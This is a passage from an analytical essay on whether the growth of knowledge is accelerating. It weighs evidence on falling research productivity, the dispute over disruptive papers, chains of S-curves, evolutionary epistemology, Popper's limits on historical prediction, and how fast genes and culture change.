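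The next table summarises several of their cases, including both versions where they calculated two. The last column converts their measure of diminishing returns into φ, assuming λ = 1.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | −6.2 or −3.5 |
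| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | −5.8 or −2.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | −1.5 or 1.9 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | −0.1 |

Research productivity rises for only one crop, and only in one version of the calculation. The results for medicine are more mixed. Years of life saved per clinical trial or publication fell overall for cancer and heart disease, but for some cancers they rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder. Research productivity rose in about 12% of the 469 firms they could follow for three decades. The firm results are less reliable than the case studies because a firm's sales depend on much besides new ideas, and the main calculation leaves out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank.

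For the economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while this growth fell by nearly half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that pace, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

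Moore's law has the highest φ in the table apart from the second cotton figure. Its research productivity still fell faster than the economy's because research effort on chips grew so quickly. A φ of 0.8 means that chip technology helps to improve itself, but not quite enough to sustain exponential growth without additional researchers.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find in this sense, but questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice greatly affects the result. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Measured by transistors added per chip each year, each researcher achieved around 165,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"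 But percentage growth is the right benchmark for the singularity argument, because a finite-time singularity requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising.

The choice of benchmark also explains why these economists report exponential growth while Rescher reports linear growth. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, each doubling of knowledge takes eight times as much effort as the one before. If effort grows exponentially, the doublings come at regular intervals. An economist who tracks K then sees exponential growth, while someone who counts each doubling as one discovery sees linear growth over time and logarithmic returns to effort. Cotton-Barratt similarly argues that Moore's law, which looks like a success, and the steady number of new drugs, which looks like stagnation, may have the same underlying cause.

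### Whether the measures miss real progress

Official statistics may undercount improvements in quality, especially when a new product does something that no old product could. In his reply to Modis in the collection by Eden and colleagues, Kurzweil describes a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of about 43 million times. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms, which a count of transistors would miss, account for a factor of about 43,000.

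Measurement error would have to be very large to explain the apparent fall in research productivity across the whole economy. Suppose total factor productivity grew by just 1% a year in the 1930s. With 23 times as many researchers and no fall in their productivity, it should now be growing by 23% a year. The official figure is between 1% and 2%, so the statistics would have to be missing more than nine-tenths of all improvement.

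A more serious possibility is that researchers were miscounted. If early records leave out a lot of research, the later increase in effort will look larger than it was. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and try to include forgotten companies, but in the 1930s many people improved machines in workshops and on farms without any research budget. Some modern research spending may also have little to do with new ideas, as when an established company does research mainly to protect its market from competitors.

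*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort and colleagues, uses 46 years of records on American firms to examine separately how many patents researchers produce and how patents relate to the growth of the firms that hold them. Patents per researcher rose, and there was little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents. Patents also remained linked to growth, but growth unrelated to patenting declined. If this is right, part of the fall in measured research productivity comes from problems elsewhere in the economy. However, the result relies on patents as a measure of ideas, and law and business strategy also affect how often firms patent.

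### The burden of what must be learned first

Ideas could get harder to find because the easy ones are gone, or because people need longer to prepare to look for them. The economist Benjamin Jones (who is not one of the four authors above) argued for the second explanation in 2009, calling it the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, a newcomer has more to learn before reaching its frontier. People can respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. Bloom and colleagues report that Jones found inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and research teams were growing.

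Longer training and narrower specialization both reduce what each researcher contributes. Someone who starts original work at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 productive years. Starting at 30 leaves 35, a loss of one-eighth. If a project that one person could once manage now takes three specialists, output per person falls by two-thirds unless the team works faster or achieves more. This burden comes from limits on human learning rather than a shortage of undiscovered facts, so better teaching or a simpler theory can lighten it. A physics student today can learn Newton's mechanics from a textbook much faster than by working through the *Principia*.

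The burden of knowledge also complicates the argument from channels of heredity. Writing and networks preserve more of what people have discovered, which helps later researchers but also gives them more to read. Existing knowledge can therefore both raise and lower the gain from research, and φ is the net effect.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

In January 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a paper in *Nature* that seemed to show science losing its capacity for breakthroughs. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on the CD index, which runs from −1, for work that builds on its predecessors without replacing them, to 1, for work that makes them obsolete. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field they examined.

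The index relies on how later authors cite a paper. In its basic form, it is

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works. R is the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 35, the score is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5 + 35), or 0.1.

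In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that missing data had produced the decline. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't record later papers as citing those references, so B and R are zero. The paper in the example would then have an F of 15 and the maximum score of 1. They found many such entries, which were more common among older papers. A plotting error had hidden these entries from the published graphs of the scores, but they remained in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues looked up the original documents, most did contain references.

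Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remained substantial after they excluded works without recorded references. They added that their critics had used a database with nearly three times as many such works as the original database. Missing references clearly distort the averages, but the two sides still disagree about how much of the decline this distortion explains.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues make a separate criticism that would apply even to perfect records. Reference lists have grown longer, which gives later authors more chances to cite a paper's predecessors. *The Memory of Science* (2016) puts the growth in references per paper at 1.8% a year, on top of 4% annual growth in the number of papers. At 1.8% a year, reference lists more than triple between 1945 and 2010. If R doubled from 35 to 70 in the example, the score would fall from 0.1 to 0.06, although nothing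 about the paper had changed.

The number of highly disruptive works each year bears more directly on the pace of discovery than the average does. Park, Leahey and Funk found that this number stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers soared. This fits Rescher's picture of steady discovery that requires ever more resources, and it doesn't support the idea that breakthroughs have stopped. However, it is weak evidence either way while the index is in dispute. The productivity studies are a better basis for the sceptics' case, because transistor counts and crop yields don't depend on citation habits.

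### When a chain of S-curves accelerates

In reply to Modis, Kurzweil argues that when one technology levels off, another takes over. In computing, engineers had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next. Through these changes, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown at least exponentially for more than a century.

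Modis replies that a chain of S-curves lies within a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, new curves arrive at shorter intervals as the large one approaches its ceiling, but each adds less than the last. Shrinking gaps between new technologies can therefore be a sign that growth is nearing its limit, whereas Kurzweil reads the shrinking gaps between milestones as a sign that progress is accelerating.

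Modis tested his idea on Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone longer than any other version before being replaced, and the next two seemed to be getting replaced sooner, so he estimated that the technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP. Product launches depend on marketing as well as engineering, so they are a poor guide to how much progress is left.

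Whether a chain of S-curves accelerates depends on how large each step is and how long it takes. Suppose the first S-curve takes 40 years.

| What each new curve does | How long it takes | Growth of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount | 40 years | Linear |
| Doubles the level | 40 years | Exponential |
| Doubles the level | Half as long as the last | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity after 80 years |
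| Adds half as much as the last | Half as long as the last | Linear, ending after 80 years |

In the last row, new technologies appear faster and faster, but their total gain never exceeds twice the gain from the first. Someone who recorded only the dates could not tell this chain from the one above it, where the total gain reaches infinity.

The amount of research each new technology requires helps determine which kind of chain occurs. Suppose each technology doubles productivity but takes ten times as much research as the last. If research effort grows by 5% a year, a new technology arrives every 46 years, and productivity grows by about 1.5% a year. If effort then stops growing, the next technology takes 180 years and the one after that takes 1,800. This chain corresponds to a φ of about −2.3, close to the estimate for the American economy. New technologies can therefore keep arriving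 while research productivity falls. The chain would accelerate only if new technologies came to require less research relative to the gains they brought, or if research effort grew at a rising rate.

The figures for the whole economy include new technologies such as the semiconductor, and they still show a steep decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one possible exception, which is that nearly all the additional researchers may have been improving existing products while a constant number searched for entirely new ones and remained as productive as ever. They consider this unlikely because it is hard to see why a growing economy would never assign more people to the more rewarding search.

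American research effort grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s, much faster than the population, because the country devoted a growing share of its resources to research. That share cannot rise forever. If 1% of a constant workforce did research today and the number of researchers grew by 4.3% a year, everyone would be a researcher in 107 years.

Effort can also depend on knowledge, as in Kremer's loop, where better technology fed more people. If S grows in proportion to K^a, substituting it into the equation gives

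dK/dt = θ·K^(φ + λa)

There is a finite-time singularity if φ + λa is above 1, even if φ alone is far below 1. Before birth rates fell, Kremer's a was 3, because doubling technology made the population eight times as large. With his estimate of φ = 0.4, the sum is 3.4 and growth is hyperbolic. With the American figure of −2.4, the sum is only 0.6, so the percentage growth rate would have fallen throughout history. The population record shows that it did not. Either discovery was easier in the past or the American figure exaggerates how hard it has become, perhaps because it counts so little of the informal invention of the 1930s.

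Low research productivity therefore raises the amount of extra research that each advance must bring about for a singularity to occur, but doesn't rule one out by itself. If φ is −2.4 and λ is 1, each 1% improvement in technology has to increase research effort by more than 3.4%. Population growth is no longer likely to provide that increase, but machines that do research might.

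## Whether genes, culture and science gain knowledge in the same sense

The estimate of φ = −2.4 describes American research over less than a century. The argument from channels places that century at the end of a series nearly four billion years long, and treats a moth's camouflage and a theory of gravity as amounts of the same quantity, K. If they are different quantities, the growth equation may still describe each one separately, but a single curve can't describe both.

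Evolutionary epistemology covers two research programmes, so accepting it does not settle whether genes, culture and science gain knowledge in the same sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one programme studies how brains and senses evolved, and the other uses ideas from biology to explain how theories and cultures change. The philosopher Michael Bradie called them the evolutionary epistemology of mechanisms and the evolutionary epistemology of theories.

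It is hard to dispute that the mechanisms of cognition evolved, since eyes and brains are organs. But this explains little about how chemists choose between theories. Only the evolutionary epistemology of theories supports the argument from channels, which works only if adaptation and science are one process running at different speeds. Losee concludes in *Philosophy of Science and the Theory of Natural Selection* that the value of comparing them depends on how much weight one gives to their differences.

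### Mutations and guesses

The most common objection is that scientists aim their guesses at a problem, whereas mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed this about mutations in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each culture to a virus that killed nearly all the bacteria. If contact with the virus had caused resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none, and some had a great many because a resistant mutant had arisen by chance generations before the virus arrived and had left many descendants.

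In *Against Evolutionary Epistemology* (1980), the philosopher Paul Thagard called the similarities between biological and scientific development "superficial". In a later passage, quoted in Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), he argued that scientists design their innovations to solve recognised problems, so the innovations are more likely than chance to solve them.

Campbell had answered this in 1960, twenty years before Thagard's paper. Variation is blind in his sense as long as it lacks foresight, and having a goal does not provide foresight. Anyone who knew in advance that a guess would succeed would already have the knowledge, so new knowledge has to come from guesses that might have failed. A chemist looking for a material that superconducts at room temperature can't tell which mixture will work until she tests it.

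Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, shows that biologists and Campbell mean different things by "blind". Biologists call mutation blind, or undirected, because a mutation's usefulness doesn't affect its chance of occurring. Campbell's test is weaker, since a guess can have a better chance than most of being right and still count as blind if it is uncertain. The difference can be put on a scale from 0 to 100%, measuring how much the factors that decide whether a variant survives also influence which variants arise. Genes are at 0. At 100%, every variant would be right the first time, as the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck supposed of living things, and selection would be unnecessary. Science is somewhere between. Genes and science are therefore in the same class for Campbell, who groups everything below 100% together, but in different classes for biologists,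 who separate 0 from everything else.

Kronfeldner gives the example of August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. His knowledge of benzene's behaviour helped him first to think of the ring and then to judge it. Kronfeldner finds that both sides now accept such facts and mostly disagree about whether to describe them in Darwin's terms.

In *Where Guesses Come From*, Stein and Lipton (1989) defend the comparison by arguing that most of the rules of thumb that guide scientists survived earlier rounds of blind trial. They compare these rules to a half-wing, which may have helped a bird's ancestors trap insects before it was any use for flying. They also think science looks more guided than it is because the failures disappear from view. A con man can create the same impression by telling half of 1,024 gamblers that one team will win and the other half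 that it will lose, then repeating this with only those who received the correct forecast. After five matches, 32 people have seen him get every result right.

Kronfeldner rejects both defences. She argues that evidence for large amounts of hidden random guessing is lacking, and that the half-wing comparison confuses two different effects, since past selection limits what can arise, while a present problem makes useful guesses more likely. Campbell's principle may still be true at a very general level. Christophe Heintz, in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, accepts it as an abstract truth but finds it insufficient for explaining how cultural change happens.

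Guidance matters to the singularity argument mainly because it saves time. Cziko compares research to feeling for a light switch in a dark room. If the switch could be in any of 100 positions in each of three dimensions, there are a million places to try. Finding the wall it is on leaves 10,000, and finding the strip of moulding it is on leaves 100. The remaining search is still blind in Campbell's sense, but 10,000 times shorter.

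Thagard's objection therefore weakens the claim that genes and science work in the same way, but it also helps to explain why science is faster. It also makes a single value of φ less plausible. Scientists use existing knowledge to choose their next guess, whereas genes have at most an indirect version of this, such as a body plan that is easy to modify. Relying on accepted ideas can also mislead scientists. For two thousand years, astronomers were so sure that the planets moved in circles that hardly anyone considered an ellipse.

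### What selection keeps

Natural selection preserves whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it represents the world correctly. A deer that runs at every rustle is nearly always wrong that a wolf is there, but it tends to outlive a deer that waits to be sure. Scientists at least try to choose theories for their explanatory power, though fashion, funding and the reputations of other scientists also influence them.

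Campbell came to doubt that selection alone distinguishes knowledge from anything else. In *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997), which two editors completed after his death, he says that variation, selection and reproduction describe the Appalachian churches his relatives attended just as well as they describe science. Languages also evolve, but nothing about Portuguese is adapted to Portugal, since Romanian would work equally well there with a dozen or so extra words for gathering cork.

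Campbell's solution was that the things a belief is about must help select it. Sharks and killer whales are not close relatives, but they have similar shapes, partly because both move through water. The properties of water that shaped these animals also helped select the equations of hydrodynamics, since equations that gave wrong answers did not last. Other influences always affect selection too, including the conventions of mathematics and the loyalties that hold a research group together.

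This makes the speed at which ideas spread a poor measure of how fast people learn. A false rumour can go round the world in the same eight hours as a true report. Cosma Shalizi asks in notes on evolutionary epistemology (2025) why beliefs steadily improve in some fields, such as bridge-building, gunnery and mathematics, and not in others. Campbell's account suggests an answer for bridge-building and gunnery, because a bridge or a gun soon exposes its designer's mistakes. Spreading ideas faster does not help much in a field where mistakes are not exposed in this way.

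In the same paper, Campbell withdrew a claim that the argument from channels relies on. In 1960 he had counted as knowledge any stored program that adapts an organism to its surroundings. He now limited the word to processes that substitute for selection by life and death, such as sight, learning and speech, which excluded genetic adaptation. This is less damaging to the argument than it sounds, because he changed his usage to avoid needlessly putting off philosophers, and he still thought that blind variation and selection produced every gain in fit. But if redefining one word can remove genes from the series, the length of the series is not much evidence of anything.

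### Adaptations that lapse and ideas that merge

In the nineteenth century, soot blackened the tree trunks around Manchester. Dark peppered moths, which birds found harder to see, replaced nearly all the pale ones. After the 1950s the air became cleaner and the pale moths returned. Being dark was an excellent way to hide from birds, but only for about a century and in one part of the world.

Thagard also contrasted genes, which have to satisfy the demands of a particular environment, with scientists, who apply general standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people usually expect science to converge on the truth, whereas evolution produces diversity. Cziko replies that scientists converge because they all face the same environment, since light behaves the same way in Sri Lanka as in Switzerland. Organisms also converge when they face the same problem, as when wings evolved separately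 in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats.

The difference remains even though the reply explains it. Because the laws of nature stay the same, a correct result in physics remains correct, and later physicists can build on it. But most of what a species has "learned" concerns conditions that change. More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and most of what was unique to them has been lost too.

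In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch agrees with Popper that genes contain knowledge, but he argues that explanations have greater reach. An explanation can solve problems that played no part in its selection, which adaptations do only occasionally. A gene for thick fur is useful where it is cold. Newton's theory of gravity also worked for moons and comets that Newton had never heard of.

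Ideas can also combine in ways that animal genes cannot. In *Universal Darwinism and Human History*, the historian David Christian observes that ideas have many parents. Gutenberg's printing press, for instance, drew on the screw press, metal casting, paper and ink, which had separate histories. A bat can't acquire feathers from a bird. Bacteria do swap genes, but distantly related animals rarely do.

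The effect on growth could be large. A shared pool of 100 techniques contains 4,950 possible pairs, but if the techniques are split evenly among ten isolated lineages, only 450 pairs are possible. The number of pairs in a shared pool grows roughly with the square of the number of techniques, so φ would be close to 2 if a fixed share of pairs proved useful and people could try them all. Nobody can try them all, and the useful share may fall. Still, separate species largely lack this source of growth, which is another reason to expect φ to differ between genes and culture.

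### Whether evolution has a direction

Even if genes contain knowledge, the amount might not tend to rise. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that complexity could grow over the history of life without any drive towards progress. Life began about as simple as it could be. Lineages that changed at random could not get much simpler, but some could become more complex. The maximum complexity therefore rose while most living things stayed simple, and bacteria are still the most common form of life.

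In a simple model of this, 1,024 lineages start at the lowest possible level of complexity. In each round, every lineage is equally likely to move up or down one level, except that a lineage at the bottom stays there instead of moving down. After ten rounds, on average, 252 lineages are at the bottom, more than at any other level, and one is ten levels up. A historian who followed only the most complex lineage would see steady progress, although nothing in the model favours moving up.

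Gould also cited measurements by Daniel McShea, who compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no general tendency towards greater complexity. This is better evidence than the rise in maximum complexity, because a real drive towards complexity should show up in ordinary lineages as well as in the most complex one.

Random spread of this kind explains a rise, but not an accelerating one. The typical height in the model grows with the square root of time, so climbing ten times as high takes a hundred times as long. This corresponds to φ = −1 in the growth equation. The maximum would rise faster if the number of lineages kept growing, or if complex lineages took larger steps. The lists of milestones do not establish that biological evolution accelerated, but if it did, Gould's simplest mechanism cannot be the whole explanation.

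Heylighen takes the opposite view in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. In information theory, information is a reduction in uncertainty. Natural selection reduces uncertainty by eliminating some variants, so Heylighen concludes that it "by definition creates information". If eight variants are equally common and only one survives, selection has created three bits. He accepts that variation produces errors and that a changed environment can make a fit organism unfit, but says that evolution is clearly progressive over the longest term.

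A process can meet this definition without improving anything. A landslide that happened to wipe out seven of the eight variants would reduce uncertainty by the same three bits. Selection acted on the Manchester moths twice, first against the pale form and then against the dark one. The two episodes together count as more information than either alone, but the population ended up roughly as it had started.

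Heylighen argues more convincingly that some improvements are useful almost everywhere. An organism or a company that does more with less energy and material has an advantage in most environments, so selection should keep favoring such improvements. This is a good reason to expect rising efficiency, but a species can become more efficient while knowing less about its surroundings. Several kinds of fish that live in dark caves, for example, have lost their eyes, probably in part because eyes use a lot of energy.

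Gould made an exception for culture, which he thought could progress because people directly pass on what they have learned and separate traditions can merge. On his view, then, human history may show a real trend towards greater knowledge that did not begin with the origin of life.

### Popper against predicting history

Popper supplied much of the theory behind the argument from channels, but he also argued that nobody can predict the course of history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have shown this "for strictly logical reasons", in words that the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. The main steps are:

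1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Mises Wire identifies the second step as the key one. Popper defended it by arguing that nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. If someone predicted that physicists would discover a theory in 2040, and worked out that theory in full today, the discovery would have happened today and the prediction would be false.

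Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what is not yet knowable. People in 1900 had no conception of nuclear power or the internet, so they could not have assigned a sensible probability to a future that contained them. Deutsch concludes that any forecast whose outcome depends on knowledge nobody has yet created is prophecy, however careful the method.

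This rules out predicting what a discovery will be, but not always when it will come. The physicists who built the Large Hadron Collider did not know whether the Higgs boson existed, but they could say that the collider would probably settle the question within some years. Chip companies planned for smaller transistors before they had worked out how to make them.

Over longer periods, however, the rate of discovery depends on what is discovered. An insurer in 1935 could estimate the next year's deaths from pneumonia fairly well, but an estimate for 1955 would have been much too high, because antibiotics had lowered the death rate. Some discoveries also change the rate of research, as the microscope and the computer did. The future value of φ depends on how hard the remaining discoveries are and how much they help with others, and nobody can examine discoveries that have not been made. A forecaster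 can assume that φ will keep its past value, but Popper's argument is a reason to trust that assumption less the further ahead the forecast reaches.

Popper's second argument applies directly to rates. A law has to pass tests on new cases, and the evolution of life on Earth is a single case. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, he says that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help us predict that it will become a butterfly. An observer of one history can find a trend, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. His example was population growth, which he said might change within a decade after continuing for centuries or longer, and the growth rate of world population did peak six years after the book came out.

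These arguments bear on Hall in particular because he builds on Popper. The first mostly does not apply to him, since he predicts a pace of change rather than any particular discovery, but the second applies more. Popper did allow conditional predictions, so Hall's forecast could be that change will outrun people's ability to cope if each new channel keeps shortening the cycle and nothing else starts to delay it. Someone would then have to show that these conditions will hold.

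A forecast that machines will soon surpass human minds is harder to defend against Popper, because it predicts that people will acquire a specific piece of knowledge. People sometimes foresee that a problem will be solved without foreseeing how, but such forecasts can be wrong about when. People have expected commercial fusion power since the 1950s, and it still doesn't exist.

The argument also affects the predictive meaning of "singularity". If Popper and Deutsch are right, prediction has been limited for as long as people have been making discoveries, so the limit cannot first appear with superhuman machines. Acceleration would instead bring the limit closer. A twenty-year plan is often safe when discoveries that upset forecasts come every fifty years, but usually not when they come every five.

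### Comparing channels without adding them up

Even if calling genetic adaptation "knowledge" is only an analogy, much of the comparison between channels still holds, because comparing their cycle times and copying errors requires no common unit of knowledge. Christian compares genetic, individual and collective learning in this way.

Adding the channels together requires a common unit, and bits, the obvious candidate, don't work. Each rung of a DNA molecule can be one of four letters, which makes two bits, so the human genome's roughly three billion rungs hold about 750 megabytes. An onion has about five times as much DNA, but that doesn't mean it contains five times as much knowledge. Adding a person's 750 megabytes of DNA to 750 megabytes of textbooks gives 1.5 gigabytes of storage, but not a quantity of knowledge that could be used as K in the growth equation.

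The break between genes and culture is more serious than the breaks between culture, writing and networks. A rule about hemlock stays the same whether someone says it aloud, writes it down or sends it over a network, so culture, writing and networks can at least add to a single stock of knowledge, even if that stock is hard to measure. A curve of its growth would start with stone tools rather than with the first cells.

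Cycle times also leave out how much each cycle achieves. If bacteria go through a million mutations for each one that helps, and a laboratory runs ten experiments for each one that succeeds, then comparing their trials per year understates the laboratory's relative rate of success by a factor of 100,000.

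## Whether culture changes faster than genes

Biologists have calculated how much information natural selection can add to a species in one generation. A low limit would help explain why genes are the slowest channel and why change sped up when culture appeared.

### How much selection can store in a generation

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane described a limit on how fast genes can change in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957). Selection replaces one version of a gene with another only if carriers of the old version die young or have fewer offspring, and a species can survive only so many such losses in each generation. Suppose a useful variant starts in one animal in a thousand. If selection is weak, the deaths needed to spread it to the whole population add up to ln 1,000, or 6.9, times the size of the population. Stronger selection hardly changes this total, because it kills more animals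 in each generation but finishes in fewer generations. Haldane allowed for rarer variants and for animals having two copies of each gene, and took 30 times the population as a typical total. If selection removes a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations, or 7,500 years in a species that breeds at 25.

Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information in bits, according to how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. Without selection, a variant carried by one animal in a thousand has one chance in a thousand of spreading to the whole species. If selection makes it universal, the species gains log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Dividing this by the 6.9 populations' worth of deaths gives 1.44 bits for each. Kimura estimated that the actual gain was about 0.29 bits a generation,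 or roughly 100 million bits since the Cambrian period if a generation lasts a year.

Later authors worked out the limit from the number of offspring. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a forum post, gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive to breed. One child in eight survives, which gives three bits, as in Heylighen's example. The post's author later warned that a simulation had not produced the expected results. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit of log₂(n/2) bits a generation, where n is the average number of offspring per pair. Worden concludes that selection added less than one bit a generation to the design of the human brain. Over two million years, or 80,000 generations, that is less than 10 kilobytes, or about three or four pages of text.

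The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual species can do far better. In his model, every animal has a genome of G positions, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

If a genome has 10,000 positions that start out at random, the average animal has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half of the population is about 40 above the average. Sex keeps producing new combinations for selection to act on, so the population gains around 30 good positions a generation at first, and nearly every position is good after about 250 generations. Without sex, the population gains about one good position a generation once its original variation has run out, so it needs about 5,000 generations. Sex is faster because useful mutations in two animals can end up in the same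 child if the animals mate, but compete if they don't. In general, a sexual population with G positions in its genome gains on the order of √G bits a generation.

Worden calls MacKay's definition of fitness absurd, because the parts of an organism have to work together. A chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. This objection is weaker than it looks, because only an animal's rank matters in MacKay's model, and ranking by a product gives the same order as ranking by the sum of the logarithms. The objection is stronger for structures that don't work at all until several parts are in place, since no sum can describe those.

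Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a limit that doesn't assume fitness is a sum. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes, compared with evolution without selection. Selection stores two bits at a DNA site if it fully determines which letter is there, but it can also store a small fraction of a bit at each of many sites. In one simulation, selection stored only 0.088 bits at each of 1,000 sites, but these added up to 88 bits and together shifted the trait far from its random value.

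Their limit can exceed the early limits by a factor of up to the population size, if selection on each site is weak. Suppose one animal out of 100 carries a useful variant. If only carriers breed, the variant takes over at once, and selection stores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. But much of this selection only makes the variant spread faster, which doesn't change the final result. Weak selection that slightly improves the variant's odds can store up to 100 times as much information for the same variation in fitness.

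For a species with the effective population size of early humans, around 10,000, the formula would allow 600 million bits in a million generations, or 600 bits a generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's estimate. Hledík and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have been so fast, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains. But the range of possible rates is so wide that the theory doesn't establish how slow genetic change has to be.

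It also can't show how much faster culture is. A reader takes in 600 bits of English in about half a minute, but is only copying information that someone else already wrote down. A bacterium also copies quickly, duplicating about nine million bits of DNA in under an hour. The limits on selection apply to new information, and nobody has worked out a comparable limit for culture.

### Artefacts, songs and finches

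A more direct approach is to measure how quickly objects and animals change. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change for artefacts and 503 for animals. The artefacts included arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes, window glass and Iroquois longhouses. The animal rates came from both field studies and the fossil record. Each artefact rate described change in a single dimension, such as length or thickness. Perreault expressed the rates in darwins. One darwin is growth or shrinkage of a trait by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years.

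Artefacts changed faster on average, but the difference depended on the time between measurements. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each group and compared the groups over equal intervals. The 50-year figures in this table come from his fitted lines.

| Interval | Typical change, animals | Typical change, artefacts | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 50 years | 3.4% | 11% | 3.2 |
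| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 5.7 |

The two lines meet at about a month, so culture's lead is small over short intervals and grows over longer ones. Perreault suspects that the true lead over short intervals is larger, because an archaeologist who finds a very different pot in the next layer may conclude that new people moved in rather than that the local pottery changed quickly.

In 2020, Ben Lambert and colleagues reported in *The pace of modern culture* that modern artefacts generally change no faster than animals. According to Inside Science, they studied songs in the American charts from 1960 to 2010, novels published between 1840 and 1890, articles in the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008, and cars sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010. They tracked traits such as the musical content of the songs, the topics of the novels and articles, and the size of the cars. The animals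 included Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth.

Much of the culture that Lambert and colleagues studied showed little net change. According to ZME Science, about a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to an average value after moving away from it. The researchers attribute this to "the action of some constraining force", in a passage quoted by Cosmos. For example, a song has to suit human hearing and a car has to fit the road.

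The choice of animals could explain most of the disagreement with Perreault. Scientific American reports that biologists had chosen to study Lambert's animals because they hoped to see evolution happen, and that these animals probably represent the upper limit of evolution's speed. In Perreault's data, an animal trait one standard deviation above its fitted line changes about four times as fast as a typical one, which is enough to cancel culture's lead over 50 years.

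The result also depends on the unit. Lambert's group used haldanes, which measure change in standard deviations per generation. Suppose a bird species' beaks average 10 mm with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, and arrowheads average 40 mm with a standard deviation of 8 mm. If both grow by 5% over the same period, they have changed equally fast in darwins, but the beaks have changed by 1 standard deviation and the arrowheads by only 0.25. Artefacts made at any one time tend to vary widely, so haldanes can make culture look slower. Perreault avoided them partly because it is unclear how long a generation of artefacts lasts.

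Culture lets a long-lived animal adapt at a pace otherwise possible only for short-lived ones, so it could be a great advantage to people even if it changed no faster than moths evolve. A moth that breeds once a year has 50 generations to adapt to a change that takes 50 years, whereas people have two or three. When Perreault recalculated his rates per generation, counting 20 years as a human generation and leaving out fossils, culture changed faster over every interval.

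### Why shorter intervals give faster rates

Perreault had to correct for the time between measurements because evolution appears faster when it is measured over shorter intervals. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich described this pattern in 1983. Rates of evolution from laboratory breeding, from animals that had recently colonised new places and from fossils differed enormously, and most of the difference was associated with the length of the interval.

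Random change alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a bone's length goes up or down by one unit each year, with equal probability. As with random changes in complexity, the typical distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of time. After 100 years it is 10 units, or 0.1 units a year. After a million years it is 1,000 units, or 0.001 units a year. Someone who measured the bone over the last century and compared the result with the fossil record would wrongly conclude that evolution had become 100 times faster.

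The size of the error depends on how the trait moves.

| How the trait moves | Change in 100 years | Change in a million years | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily in one direction | 100 | 1,000,000 | none |
| At random | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| Back and forth within fixed limits | 10 | 10 | 10,000 times |

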